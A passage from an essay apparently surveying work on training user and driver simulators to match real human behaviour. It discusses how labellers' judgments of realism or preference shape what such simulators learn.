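Other recent work tries to reproduce more than the wording of a reply. *HumanLM* (2026) rewards simulators for matching a user's underlying states, and tests them on data such as email threads, book reviews and about 50,000 responses to political posts. *MIMESIS* (2026) trains simulated users on 13 categories of realistic behaviour, including difficult behaviour that an assistant model might avoid. The training raised scores on two tests of similarity to real users by 1.7 and 6.3 points, and the simulators remained cooperative when the scenario didn't call for difficult behaviour. A labeller asked which message was better might well have rejected the messages that showed difficult behaviour.

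### Whose idea of human behaviour?

The wording of the question therefore determines much of what the agent learns. If labellers judge which behaviour is better, the agent can improve on people. Asking them which is more realistic discourages that, but their answers are still opinions, and they are usually not the people being modelled.

In Cao's study, anyone with driving experience could be a labeller, but the recordings came from two cities. If drivers in one of those cities often merge into small gaps, a labeller from elsewhere might call that unrealistic, and the simulator would learn to do it less often than real drivers do. Comparing the simulator's accelerations with recorded ones is only a partial check, because a car could accelerate by realistic amounts in the wrong places.

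Asking the people being modelled wouldn't necessarily solve this. About half of Basu's participants could not pick out their own driving, and the style they thought was theirs was usually the one they preferred, so asking them which car drove like them would have produced nearly the same answers as asking which car they preferred. The researchers could tell participants' actual style from the one they thought was theirs only because they had recorded how each person drove.
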